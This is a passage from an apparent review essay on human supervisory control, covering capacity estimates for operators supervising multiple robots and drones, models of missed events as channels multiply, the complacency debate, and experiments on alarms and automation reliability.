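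Some of the resulting advice makes obvious sense. The operator should stop sending robots into the building in the last three minutes and, from the sixth minute, make sure that those inside have a good route out. Between the second and fifth minutes, the operator should correct fewer routes and concentrate on jobs the robots can't do themselves. But the schedule also gave priority to correcting routes in the first minute, and the researchers could not see why that would help.

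For eight robots, the model predicted that people who followed the schedule would collect more than one extra object and lose less than half as many robots, raising the score by nearly three points.

Twelve new people then tried the mission with eight robots in three ways. They chose the robots themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a "Next" button that let the computer choose. They followed the schedule about half the time without help, about 60 percent of the time with the highlights, and over 95 percent with the button. Choosing at random would have matched it 30 percent of the time.

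Contrary to the prediction, people scored slightly lower when the computer chose, and the differences between the three versions were far from significant (p = 0.61). The test was less sensitive than it could have been, because it treated the 36 missions as if 36 different people had done them, when each person had used all three versions. But a more sensitive test would hardly have shown the predicted gain, since the average was lower.

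Two errors in the model's inputs explain much of the failure. First, a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time to find a city from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers corrected for this, but the model still predicted too many objects. Second, people took 1.6 seconds longer to help a robot when the computer had chosen it than they had in the first study, apparently because they had to work out what was going on with the robot before they could help. People who choose a robot themselves do part of this work while choosing.

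Once the researchers entered the longer times, the model's predictions agreed with the results. The simulation itself therefore seems reasonably sound, but nobody knew the right times until after the experiment. The model assumed that look duration would stay the same, and the schedule changed it. The same error could occur in any capacity estimate that takes D from one system and applies it to another that directs attention differently.

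The best schedule also depends on the person. According to the model, the same schedule remained best when switching times were halved or doubled, but not when the time people took to find a city changed greatly. A schedule fitted to the average operator could therefore be wrong for someone who is unusually fast or slow at finding cities.

Crandall and colleagues concluded that models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Eight of the twelve people liked the highlights best, and eight liked the "Next" button least, often because they were frustrated that they couldn't help the robot they wanted. Several said the highlights drew their attention to a robot they might have missed. But the button also made the work feel easier, and the highlights didn't significantly raise the score either. The case for guidance therefore rests mostly on people's preferences, along with the sensible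 point that a person can ignore bad advice.

### Estimates for drone fleets

Engineers still use the simple ratio. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used it to decide how many drones to include in a test of a new display, which shows the pilot a three-dimensional miniature of the buildings the drones are inspecting. They cite Cummings and Mitchell but leave out wait times, dividing the average interval between a drone's requests by the average time a request takes. This gives the same answer as Senders's load sum.

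| Reason for attention | Time needed (seconds) | How often, per drone | Share of the pilot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off after charging | 5 | Once every 526 seconds | 0.9% |
| Manual control after a GPS error | 38 | 0.4 times every 420 seconds | 3.6% |
| Planning a new route | 51 | 0.4 times every 420 seconds | 4.9% |

Each drone takes 9.4 percent of the pilot's time, so the limit is 10.6 drones. The times came from trials with three pilots. Six others then supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each. The researchers paused the simulation three times, each time hiding the display and asking what the drones were doing.

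| Drones | Awareness of drone status (maximum 1) | Points inspected per drone | Workload rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that the practical limit was around ten drones, matching the calculated limit. The results don't clearly support that number. Pilots' awareness of the drones fell mostly between 5 and 10 drones, when they should still have had time to spare. The number of points inspected kept rising, from about 200 with 5 drones to 380 with 10 and 480 with 15, out of 532. The largest fleet may have inspected fewer points per drone partly because few points were left.

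More than half of the calculated load comes from planning new routes, which is largely optional because the drones can choose their own. Without it, each drone would take only 4.6 percent of the pilot's time and the limit would be about 22 drones. Several pilots did something like this when they had 15 drones. One said that with a large fleet he gave up trying to improve the plan and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. The number of drones a person can supervise therefore depends heavily on what counts as adequate supervision.

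These estimates rely on clicks and timings, not on where operators look. *Attune* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that could help fill this gap. It records people's gaze while they watch several robots, then replays it so that they can explain each shift. Gaze patterns varied between operators. Zhou aims to help designers make robots that attract attention when they need it and release it when they don't, so the tool doesn't yet give a limit on how many robots one person can supervise.

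Commanding vehicles in groups, as two of the *FleetScape* pilots suggested, could also raise the limit. If one look can serve g vehicles at once, the formula becomes N = g/(2WD), and in the earlier example with 4-second looks, groups of five would raise the limit from 2.5 vehicles to 12.5. But this works only if all the vehicles in a group need the same thing at the same time. If the *FleetScape* pilots could plan a route for five drones as quickly as for one, their limit would rise from 10.6 to about 18 rather than 53, because each drone would still have its own GPS errors and take-offs.

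With enough autonomy, one person can nominally supervise far larger groups. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites field studies by Adams and colleagues from a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. If each robot had needed as much individual attention as a *FleetScape* drone, the work would have filled the time of more than nine people. By law, one person in the United States may not fly more than one small civil drone at a time without a waiver.

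## What the models predict about missed events as channels multiply

A capacity estimate gives the number of vehicles at which an operator runs out of time, but not the number of *missed events*. A missed event is one that needed a response but that the operator did not notice while a response could still help. Operators can miss events while looking elsewhere even when they have time to spare, and they may still catch most of the important ones when overloaded.

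The reasoning behind the models gives predictions about misses only after someone specifies how often events happen, how long they last and how the person looks around. The figures for channels, looks and events in the examples below are made up.

### When two channels need attention at once

Senders and colleagues equated the chance of failure at any moment with the chance that two or more signals demand attention at that moment. Suppose that each of N channels needs attention for a fraction p of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none needs it is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that exactly one does is Np(1 − p)^(N − 1). The chance of failure is what remains:

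1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1).

If each channel independently needs attention 10 percent of the time, the chance that two or more need it at once is about 5 percent for four channels, 19 percent for eight and 49 percent for sixteen. When each channel rarely needs attention, this chance depends mostly on the number of pairs of channels, so going from four channels to eight nearly quadruples it.

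Eight channels that each need 10 percent of the operator's time would pass Senders's test for a panel, since together they need only 80 percent. Yet if their demands arise independently, at least two of them need attention at once for almost a fifth of the time. Sixteen such channels need 160 percent of the operator's time, so no operator could keep up with them, however skilled.

The chance that two or more channels will need attention at once depends much more on the work each channel brings than on the number of channels. With sixteen channels that each need attention 2.5 percent of the time, that chance is 6 percent, hardly more than with four channels at 10 percent each.

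The formula also treats every need as ending by itself, whether or not anyone deals with it. In supervisory work, a need usually lasts until the operator gets to it, and others may arise in the meantime. Queueing theory can represent this, and Senders and colleagues had already proposed it in 1966 as a general way to analyse simultaneous demands and overload. Conditional sampling would supply the probabilities.

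Senders and Posner (1976), in *A Queueing Model of Monitoring and Supervisory Behaviour*, applied the idea to people who supervise industrial plants. These supervisors watch many displays, some showing current values and others a record of the past, and no longer control the process directly. Senders and Posner cite Posner's earlier analysis, with Bernholtz, of closed queueing networks. In a closed queue, the number of customers is fixed, and each one leaves after being served and returns after a delay. This suits a panel because it has a fixed number of channels, and a channel already waiting can't join the queue a second time.

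Even the simplest closed queue shows the effect. Suppose that each channel, once the operator has dealt with it, needs nothing for an average of 45 seconds and then needs an average of 5 seconds of attention. Both times are exponentially distributed, and the operator takes requests in the order they arrive. A channel that never had to wait would again need attention 10 percent of the time.

| Channels | Two or more need attention, if needs end by themselves | Two or more need attention, if needs last until served | Average wait (seconds) | Requests that wait over 10 seconds |
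|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 11% | 1.8 | 6% |
| 8 | 19% | 45% | 6.3 | 24% |
| 16 | 49% | 97% | 31 | 87% |

Overlaps are about twice as common as the simple formula predicts, because other channels can start to need attention while one is waiting. An overlap doesn't always cause a failure, though. With eight channels, two or more need attention at once 45 percent of the time, but only 24 percent of requests wait longer than ten seconds. If a ten-second delay does no harm, counting overlaps considerably overstates the problem with eight channels. With sixteen channels, the two measures give similar results because nearly every request waits longer than ten seconds.

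Senders and colleagues knew of a method, developed by Siegel and Wolf, that dealt with time limits directly. It simulated an operator working through a series of subtasks, using the average time for each, the variation in that time and the chance of success, and counted how often the operator finished and how often time ran out. The input figures came from people who operated similar systems, so Senders and colleagues thought the method would be hard to apply to systems that existed only on paper, which were the ones they most wanted to cover.

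### Events that disappear

In a queueing model, the operator knows that something is waiting. An operator who has to look at a channel to discover an event may miss one that ends before they look, such as a person walking through the edge of a drone's camera picture.

Suppose that every look is an instant, that the operator makes one every 2 seconds, and that events last 10 seconds. The operator notices an event if at least one look lands on its channel while it lasts. Five looks fall within each event. If the operator goes round N channels in a fixed order, those five looks land on five different channels, so for more than five channels

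chance of a miss = 1 − 5/N.

With five channels or fewer, the operator gets round all of them in time and misses nothing. If the operator instead picks a channel at random for every look, each of the five looks has a 1/N chance of being the right one, and

chance of a miss = (1 − 1/N)^5.

With four channels, the fixed rotation misses no events and random looking misses about 24 percent. With eight channels, they miss 37.5 and about 51 percent, and with sixteen, 69 and about 72 percent. Random looking does worse because it sometimes returns to a channel the operator has just checked. With sixteen channels, five random looks still reach 4.4 different channels on average, so the fixed rotation has only a small advantage. The rotation helps most when there are few enough channels for the operator to check them all.

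These are rates per event, and more channels also produce more events. The next table assumes that each channel produces six an hour.

| Channels | Events per hour | Missed per hour, fixed rotation | Missed per hour, random looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 48 | 18 | 25 |
| 16 | 96 | 66 | 70 |

With a fixed rotation, going from eight to sixteen channels multiplies the miss rate by 1.8 and the number of misses by 3.7.

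The number of events caught hardly changes. With a fixed rotation, the operator catches 24 an hour with four channels, 30 with eight and 30 with sixteen. Once there are too many channels to check in time, every look has the same 1 in 60 chance of finding an event, however many channels there are. Going from eight channels to sixteen therefore adds 48 misses an hour and no catches. It also takes looks away from the first eight channels, where the operator now catches 15 events an hour instead of 30. Whether this is a bad arrangement depends on who would otherwise have watched the extra channels. If nobody would have, the operator does as much good as before, but across sixteen channels instead of eight.

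People follow neither a strict rotation nor a lottery, so it is useful to have a formula for any pattern of looking. If T is the revisit interval, which may vary, and events last d seconds and start at random times, then

chance of a miss = average of max(T − d, 0) / average of T.

An event lasting d seconds can be missed only if it begins more than d seconds before the next look. Long intervals cause most misses because an event is more likely to begin during one and more likely to end before the next look. If the operator returns to a channel exactly every 16 seconds, a 10-second event has a 37.5 percent chance of going unseen. If half the intervals are 8 seconds and half are 24, the chance rises to 44 percent, even though the average interval is still 16 seconds.

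Miss rates are difficult to estimate from the older models. Senders and colleagues pointed out that the sampling-theorem model estimates only the average interval between looks and provides no basis for estimating how the intervals vary. The usual eye-tracking measure, the percentage of time spent on a display, has a similar gap. Mumaw and Billman, writing about pilots, note that it captures the central tendency of a group but does not preserve when the looks occurred.

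Some events persist until the operator deals with them. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, defined a failure as a permanent change that keeps a system's outputs outside their proper range for long enough to need human intervention. The operator will find such a failure eventually, but may find it late. With N channels and one look every 2 seconds, a fixed rotation takes N seconds on average to reach the right channel, and random looking takes 2N − 1. For sixteen channels, that is 16 seconds or 31. If the operator has to respond within 10 seconds, the earlier miss rates apply unchanged, with the 10 seconds now being the time allowed for a response. If the operator has five minutes, that is ample time to find the failure even among sixteen channels.

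### Rare events on quiet channels

Most of the models assign more looks to channels that change often, which reduces the total number of misses but concentrates the remaining ones on channels that rarely change.

Suppose an operator watches two busy channels with 24 events an hour each and six quiet ones with 2 an hour each, for a total of 60 events an hour. Events last 10 seconds, as before, and the operator still picks channels at random, but now with unequal chances. If a channel gets a share s of the looks, the operator misses a fraction (1 − s)^5 of its events.

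| How the operator divides looks | Share for each busy channel | Share for each quiet channel | Busy events missed | Quiet events missed | Total missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 12.5% | 12.5% | 51% | 51% | 31 |
| In proportion to events | 40% | 3.3% | 8% | 84% | 14 |
| For the fewest total misses | 47% | 1.1% | 4% | 95% | 13 |

Looking at each channel in proportion to how often events occur on it cuts total misses by more than half, but the operator now misses 84 percent of the events on the quiet channels instead of 51 percent. To miss the fewest events overall, the operator would have to ignore the quiet channels almost entirely. The operator is about twelve times as likely to find an event when looking at a busy channel as at a quiet one, and so does better to keep looking at the busy channels until most looks there show events already seen.

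This would be unacceptable if a quiet channel showed an engine fire. If missing an event on a quiet channel is twelve times as harmful as missing one on a busy channel, the difference in harm exactly cancels the difference in frequency, and the best division is equal shares. The operator then misses half of all events. Giving rare events a high value, as Carbonell's queue and the SEEV model do, protects them only by taking looks from other channels, because the operator still has one look every 2 seconds. The extra looks that Senders's students gave slow dials, whatever the reason, provide some protection against missing rare events.

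An alarm or a conspicuous change draws the operator's eyes to an event when it happens. If alarms did this for nine out of ten events on quiet channels, an operator who looked at each channel in proportion to its events would miss about 8 percent of those events instead of 84 percent, without any more routine looks at those channels. Eisma and colleagues accordingly recommended making the critical elements of a display salient.

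But an alarm can signal only what the automation has detected. If the automation misses a rare event, the operator has to find it by routine looking. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Devlin, Pak and colleagues, 2023) tested people with a system that was perfect except for one miss and one false alarm. About twice as many people caught the false alarm as caught the miss.

Conditional sampling helps with problems that develop gradually. If a tank is slowly overfilling, the operator can see that the level is a little high and check it again sooner. A valve that jams between checks gives no such warning, so only the next routine check or an alarm will catch it.

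### Does a miss prove complacency?

When someone supervising automation misses a failure, investigators often blame *complacency*, meaning that the person trusted the system too much and checked it too little. The term has been contentious in aviation for decades. Earl Wiener asked in the title of a 1981 talk whether it was useful for air safety.

In 2000, Neville Moray, who wrote the 1980 report on supervisory control, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed events. They argued that saying an operator monitors too little requires a standard for how much is enough. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so there must be a best way to divide looks among them, and even an operator who follows it perfectly will miss events. In the example above, the operator with the fewest total misses misses 95 percent of the events on quiet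 channels. If an experiment put one failure on a quiet channel and counted who caught it, this operator would nearly always miss it and would look complacent.

A fair test therefore has to record where people looked and compare it with where they should have looked. People were complacent only if they looked at the automation less often than the best strategy requires, whether or not they caught the failure. Those who looked more often than it requires were too suspicious and may have missed events elsewhere as a result.

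Moray and Inagaki also thought that the word "complacency" misplaced the blame. They wrote that so-called complacent behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation. The arithmetic at least partly supports them. If an operator has sixteen channels and can check only five in time, no change of attitude will bring the miss rate to zero, but fewer channels or a good alarm might.

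Researchers who study complacency can reply that their case rests on comparisons between groups, not on single misses. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993 that people were more likely to miss automation failures when the automation was highly reliable, and later experiments found complacency in experts as well as novices. If two groups have the same displays and other tasks but one misses far more events, the fact that everyone misses something does not explain the difference.

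This is a good reply, but it leaves room for an objection. More reliable automation fails less often, so perhaps people should check it less often. The group with reliable automation would then miss a larger share of failures because it was dividing its attention sensibly. Settling this requires working out the best strategy for each group.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson (2004) modeled a flight simulation in which people did several tasks at once, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that incurred a higher penalty than necessary.

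So far this favors the complacency researchers, because it rules out the explanation that reliable automation needed fewer looks in that task. But the same people monitored more efficiently over time, which looks more like learning the task. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency as the reason for the poor performance, presumably because growing trust in a system that hardly ever fails should make monitoring worse.

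The conclusion is open to doubt even if the calculation is correct. People could have trusted the automation too much from the start and corrected themselves slowly. Any optimum also depends on the penalties the modeler assigns. In the example with quiet channels, raising the penalty for a quiet miss from 1 to 12 raises the best share for each of those channels from 1.1 percent to 12.5 percent. An operator who gave them 5 percent each would be overcautious under the lower penalty and badly complacent under the higher one. Moray himself had written in 1980 that penalties and rewards may come from the system's specifications or from the operator's own estimates, and the two need not agree.

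Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, described an operator who weighs the lower workload of checking less against the risk that the automation will fail. She found that complacency effects are most likely with automation that people perceive as highly reliable, and that heavy demands from other tasks make them worse. She proposed replacing the word "complacency" with two questions: did the person see the risk, and if so, did they accept it? An operator who thinks a failure is ten times rarer than it is will look too seldom, even if they divide their attention perfectly given that belief. Better information could correct this mistake, and calling it complacency only adds blame. An operator who knows the risk and can't be bothered to check is a different case. We can't distinguish these operators by miss counts or eye movements alone, since both would look too seldom.

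### Which way the assumptions push the predictions

The examples assume that events on different channels are unrelated. Moray thought this assumption was a habit of psychology laboratories, and called the real world "rather closely coupled", particularly where engineers have designed it. When events are related, the predictions can be too pessimistic. If every event appears on two of eight channels and the operator will recognize it on either, random looking misses 24 percent of events, the same as with four channels, instead of 51 percent.

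Coupling can also make the predictions too optimistic. A gust of wind or the loss of a radio link may cause trouble for several drones at once. The formula for independent needs is then a poor guide to the chance of an overlap, and the last vehicle in the queue has to wait for all the others. Whether coupling makes the predictions too pessimistic or too optimistic depends on whether the channels display the same event or have separate problems with a common cause. Cockpit instruments often display the same event, while a drone fleet probably has more of the separate problems, although both can occur there.

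The time each look takes matters as much as the number of channels. If looks come every 4 seconds instead of every 2, a fixed rotation through eight channels takes 32 seconds and misses 69 percent of 10-second events, the same as sixteen channels with a look every 2 seconds. If looks come every second, the eight-channel rotation misses none. Mumaw and Billman suggest that skilled pilots may get information from each look more efficiently, so a prediction based on novices' look durations could greatly overestimate how many events experts miss. Newer displays may instead increase the time between looks. Moray noted in 1980 that operators who used to glance along a wall of dials would increasingly have to call up each reading on a screen, which takes longer than moving the eyes.

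Treating each look as an instant slightly overstates the miss rate, because a person who spends 2 seconds on a channel can also see an event that begins during the look. Allowing for this lowers the fixed rotation's miss rate from 37.5 to 25 percent for eight channels, and from 69 to 62.5 percent for sixteen. But the examples also assume that the operator moves to the next channel immediately after finding an event, which is much too optimistic for vehicles. An operator who deals with 30 events an hour and spends 20 seconds on each stops scanning for ten minutes of that hour. Any 10-second event that begins in the first half of one of those interruptions ends before scanning resumes.

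The models assume that people notice nothing in their peripheral vision, so they predict too many missed events for large moving pointers on one screen. People caught fewer crossings on such a display when Eisma and colleagues hid the dials they weren't looking at. The assumption is about right for text or for vehicles on separate pages.

The examples underestimate misses in this respect, because they assume that a look at the right channel always reveals the event. If the operator overlooks the event on one look in five, checking eight channels in order misses 50 percent of 10-second events instead of 37.5 percent. A second look would often catch the event, but the operator returns to each channel only every 16 seconds, by which time a 10-second event has ended.

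## Missed events measured as vehicles were added

Experimenters can plant events in a simulated mission and count how many the operator reports. To measure the effect of an extra vehicle, they also have to vary the number of vehicles while keeping the rest of the work the same. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) found only one earlier study that came close to this. In that study, by Murray and Caldwell, people responded more slowly as they watched more displays, but the tasks were much simpler than flying a drone.

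### One aircraft or two

Wickens and colleagues had 36 student pilots fly simulated reconnaissance drones. Each pilot flew one mission with a single drone and another with two. Each drone flew ten legs and had its own monitor, joystick and keypad.

On each leg, the pilot steered to a set of coordinates, circled the building there, zoomed in the camera and answered a question about the tanks or helicopters beside it. On the way, the pilot also watched for a camouflaged bunker and for gauge failures. The bunker was somewhere along the leg, and pilots could generally see it only by looking straight at it. The four gauges had bars that drifted up and down at 0.01 to 0.025 Hz. In a failure, one bar moved into a red zone and stayed there for about 30 seconds. If the pilot hadn't pressed a button by then, the failure counted as a miss.

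The pilots worked in three groups of twelve. One group steered by hand and read everything from the screens. The second also steered by hand, but heard spoken instructions and an alarm for each gauge failure. The third had an autopilot that flew straight to the coordinates the pilot typed in.

| Group | Aircraft | Bunkers missed | Gauge failures missed | Seconds to notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
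| Screens only | 1 | 43% | 15% | 7.2 |
| Screens only | 2 | 60% | 27% | 10.9 |
| Speech and alarms | 1 | 55% | 8% | 3.6 |
| Speech and alarms | 2 | 72% | 2% | 3.9 |
| Autopilot | 1 | 8% | 7% | 8.3 |
| Autopilot | 2 | 21% | 17% | 11.2 |

Pilots missed significantly more bunkers with two aircraft than with one, and the increase was about the same in every group. They also took about three seconds longer to notice gauge failures, unless they had alarms. The rise in missed gauge failures was significant only for the autopilot group, because each pilot saw too few failures to give precise rates.

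The second aircraft did not affect how accurately the pilots steered or how well they answered the questions at each building. The pilots seem to have put the main job first and monitored less well, as a model that gives weight to value would predict.

Pilots who steered by hand also missed some bunkers because the aircraft strayed off course and the bunkers never appeared on camera. Of the bunkers that did appear, the screens-only group missed 24 percent with one aircraft and 48 percent with two. (The overall detection rate implies about 41 percent for two, so the 48 percent figure is uncertain.) Pilots with the autopilot missed far fewer, even though it kept every bunker in view. With no steering to do, they could spend more time on the camera picture.

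With two aircraft instead of one, pilots missed a larger share of the bunkers but found more in total, because the aircraft passed twice as many. The autopilot group found about 16 of 20 with two aircraft, compared with 9 of 10 with one. The screens-only group found 8 of 20, compared with 6 of 10.

The delays allow a rough check on whether the pilots looked at the gauges at random moments. A pilot who did, and who took 7.2 seconds on average to notice the failures he caught, should miss only about 2 percent of failures that last 30 seconds. The screens-only group missed 15 percent with one aircraft. With two aircraft, their average delay implies that they should have missed 18 percent, but they missed 27 percent. So there must have been long spells in which they either didn't look at the gauges or looked and noticed nothing. Nobody recorded their eye movements, so we can't tell which.

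The researchers took the extra three seconds to mean that pilots switched between the two workstations about every three seconds. That is possible, but a few long absences could produce the same average.

### Testing the single-channel assumption

The experiment also tested how people combine tasks. On the strict single-channel view, a pilot with one task on each screen needs as much time to do both together as to do them one after the other. Wickens favors *multiple resource theory*, in which sight and hearing draw on partly separate resources, as do perceiving and responding, and verbal and spatial tasks. A pilot should then be able to listen for an alarm while inspecting a picture and do both nearly as well as either alone.

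Wickens and colleagues picked out the moments when a task on one screen overlapped with a task on the other. In the screens-only group, the two tasks together took longer than the sum of their separate times. The pilots were apparently switching back and forth and losing time with each switch. In the group with alarms, handling a gauge failure on one screen and inspecting a target on the other took less than the sum, so the pilots must have done part of the work in parallel. There were too few such overlaps for a statistical test.

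Strict single-channel theory also predicts that tasks will queue. If the pilot finishes one task before starting the next, the response time to the later task should increase by one second for each second earlier it arrives. The researchers found no such relation (the correlation was 0.13, where the theory requires a strongly negative one). This counts against the "cognitive lockup" that Moray and Rotenberg reported in 1986, when people dealing with one failed system took much longer to notice that another had failed. Wickens and colleagues acknowledged that the result doesn't rule out a single channel that switches quickly between tasks.

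They also found that pilots finished the first task sooner when the second followed closely, with a correlation of 0.68, and suggested that the pilots had sped up to cope. I am wary of this finding.

 

The comparison included only overlapping tasks, and a second task that arrives after 60 seconds can overlap only with a first task that lasts longer than 60 seconds. Later second tasks would therefore be paired with longer first tasks whether or not people hurried.

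A cruder theory, which assumes one general pool of effort, predicted some measures well. The researchers rated the demands of each task from 0 to 2 and added up the ratings of tasks performed at the same time. Across the six combinations of group and number of aircraft, the totals correlated 0.93 with bunker detection, but only 0.49 with the detection of gauge failures and 0.18 with the time taken to detect them. The theory cannot represent the difference between seeing a failure and hearing an alarm, which had the largest influence on the gauge results.

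The alarms' success is weaker evidence for separate resources than it seems, because an alarm also tells the pilot when to look. Even a person with a single channel could stop checking the gauges and would notice failures sooner. Better evidence comes from overlapping tasks that took less time together than the sum of their separate times, but there is little of it.

Alarms helped pilots who were busy inspecting a target in this experiment, but had not in an earlier one with a single aircraft. Wickens and colleagues attributed the change to the small cash prizes they had added for the best performers. They concluded that pilots in the earlier experiment had chosen to ignore the alarms rather than been unable to take them in. But this compares two separate experiments, so other differences between them could explain the change.

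### Four robots or eight

In *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), thirty people supervised four simulated ground robots in one half-hour scenario and eight in another. The robots followed planned routes and sent back video, shown as small pictures that participants could click to enlarge. Participants had to find ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs among soldiers and civilians, and any target they didn't mark counted as a miss. Half the participants also had RoboLeader, a program that proposed new routes when something blocked a robot's way.

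Both scenarios had 20 targets, so the extra robots added pictures to watch but no targets. People found an average of 15.2 targets with four robots and 12.4 with eight. The share of insurgents they missed rose from 32 to 47 percent, and the share of bombs they missed rose from 16 to 29 percent. Their average score on five questions about the mission fell from 2.4 to 1.3.

RoboLeader shortened the missions by about three minutes but didn't significantly change how many targets people found. It had only six route changes to handle in each scenario, whereas the drone autopilot took over steering that pilots otherwise had to do throughout the flight. People with RoboLeader also enlarged fewer pictures, which Chen and colleagues called complacency. That seems harsh, because shorter missions leave less time for clicking, and the number of clicks wasn't significantly related to the number of targets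 found.

We can compare the results of the two experiments with the predictions for fixed and random looking. Both predictions assume that doubling the number of vehicles halves the looks each one gets. If an operator checks the vehicles in a fixed order and is already too slow to catch every event, the chance of catching one halves. If the looks fall at random, the new miss rate is the square root of the old one, so a miss rate of 24 percent rises to √0.24, or 49 percent.

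| What people missed | Before doubling | Predicted, fixed order | Predicted, random looking | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers on camera, screens only | 24% | 62% | 49% | 48% |
| Bunkers, autopilot | 8% | 54% | 28% | 21% |
| Gauge failures, screens only | 15% | 58% | 39% | 27% |
| Gauge failures, autopilot | 7% | 54% | 26% | 17% |
| Insurgents and bombs, four to eight robots | 24% | 62% | 49% | 38% |

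Misses rose much less than the fixed order predicts, and in four of the five rows less than random looking predicts, most likely because the looks didn't halve. A pilot with one aircraft probably looked at the map more often than necessary, and could take some of the time for the second aircraft from those glances. With the robots, people may also have noticed movement in the small pictures out of the corner of their eye.

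The square-root rule works just as well if people sometimes look at a target without recognizing it, as long as every look has the same chance of success. A good fit therefore can't show whether people missed targets because they didn't look or because they looked and didn't recognize them. Each experiment tested only two team sizes, so the results also can't show whether misses climb steadily or jump once a team passes some critical size. In a third comparison, Chen, Durlach and others (2008) gave people either one vehicle or three, and people detected fewer targets with three.

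### Unnoticed changes on a busy map

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) kept the number of vehicles fixed at one drone and one ground robot and varied only the workload. In the first experiment, sixteen people flew five-minute missions. They identified targets that the drone had found, restarted the robot whenever it stopped, and answered radio messages that carried their call sign. Eight times in each mission, an icon on the map jumped two grid squares. People were supposed to press the space bar when they noticed a jump, and each jump without a press counted as a miss.

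People missed most of the jumps. When the drone had ten targets to identify, they missed 58 percent of the jumps that happened during that work, and with twenty targets they missed 72 percent. They missed 87 percent of the jumps that coincided with the robot stopping, when a status bar flashed. The researchers had expected the flash to mask the change, but the stop also gave people something to do in another window, which may explain some of the misses.

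These rates are far higher than those for gauge failures in the two-aircraft experiment. A gauge in the red zone looks wrong to anyone who glances at it within 30 seconds, but an icon that has jumped looks normal in its new place, so someone who looks later can notice the change only by remembering where the icon was. People could therefore have seen the icon clearly and still missed the change. We can't tell how often this happened without a record of where they looked.

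Other studies of military displays found the same weakness in people who had no vehicles to supervise. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, used a naval display with eight objects. On nearly a third of trials, people needed two or more attempts to pick out the object that had changed, and on 15 percent they were still doing no better than guessing after three wrong choices. Paula Durlach, a psychologist at the Army Research Institute, found that people noticed fewer than half of the icon changes that coincided with the end of another task. She recommended a tool that shows the operator a list of what changed during an interruption.

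People also miss more changes when several happen at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people noticed a change 79.6 percent of the time when it happened alone and 69.3 percent when two others happened with it. They noticed all three only 37 percent of the time. If they noticed each change independently with a chance of 69.3 percent, they would notice all three 33 percent of the time, so most of the drop to 37 percent comes from counting only the times they noticed all three. The low rate still matters when several vehicles in a fleet run into trouble at once.

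The closest test of whether people miss more events on quiet channels comes from the radio messages. In a second experiment with sixteen other people, Parasuraman and colleagues varied how many of the 20 messages carried the participant's own call sign. People responded correctly to 87 percent when 16 of the messages were for them, and to 65 percent when only four were. In the first experiment, rarer calls had only slowed responses, from 2.3 to 3.4 seconds. The messages came over a loudspeaker as well as on the screen, so looking too rarely can't fully explain the misses. People apparently also respond less reliably to events they don't expect. Comparing misses on busy and quiet vehicles would be a more direct test, but neither Wickens and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this.

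The second experiment also added software that identified the drone's targets. Without it, people missed 77 percent of the icon jumps in the second half of the mission. When everyone got the software at the halfway point, they missed 57 percent. In an "adaptive" version, people got it only if they had noticed fewer than half of the first four jumps, and they missed 42 percent.

In the adaptive missions, the software came on only if the person failed a test, which happened in 60 of the 64 missions. It came on at the same point as in the missions where everyone got it, and leaving out the people who passed didn't change the results. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that it helps to adapt automation to the individual, but the difference between the two versions needs another explanation, because they gave almost everybody the same help at the same time. The finding that the software helped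 at all is much more secure.

### Alarms that are often wrong

The alarms in the two-aircraft experiment never failed. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested imperfect alarms, and this time recorded where pilots looked. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a single aircraft with much the same tasks, including ten gauge failures of 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm missed one of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, while the fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

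| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures missed while inspecting a target | 8% | 0% | 58% | 42% |
| Seconds to respond while inspecting | 11.5 | 4.8 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Seconds to first look at the gauges while inspecting | 19 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Share of looking time on the gauges in routine flight | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
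| Bunkers missed in routine flight | 11% | 18% | 25% | 39% |

In routine flight, no pilot in any group missed a gauge failure. But when pilots were busy inspecting a target, an unreliable alarm was much worse than none. Pilots who had heard false alarms missed 58 percent of failures, even though their alarm had announced nine out of ten. In the made-up example of quiet channels, an alarm that drew the operator's eyes to nine out of ten events cut misses to about 8 percent. That figure depends on operators responding to every alarm, which these pilots had learned not to do.

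The pilots were slow to look at the gauges, and after looking they took about another seven seconds to respond. Wickens and colleagues thought they were checking whether the failure was real. With a perfect alarm, pilots responded almost as soon as they looked. A model that counts an event as noticed when the gaze lands on it would leave out the delay between looking and responding.

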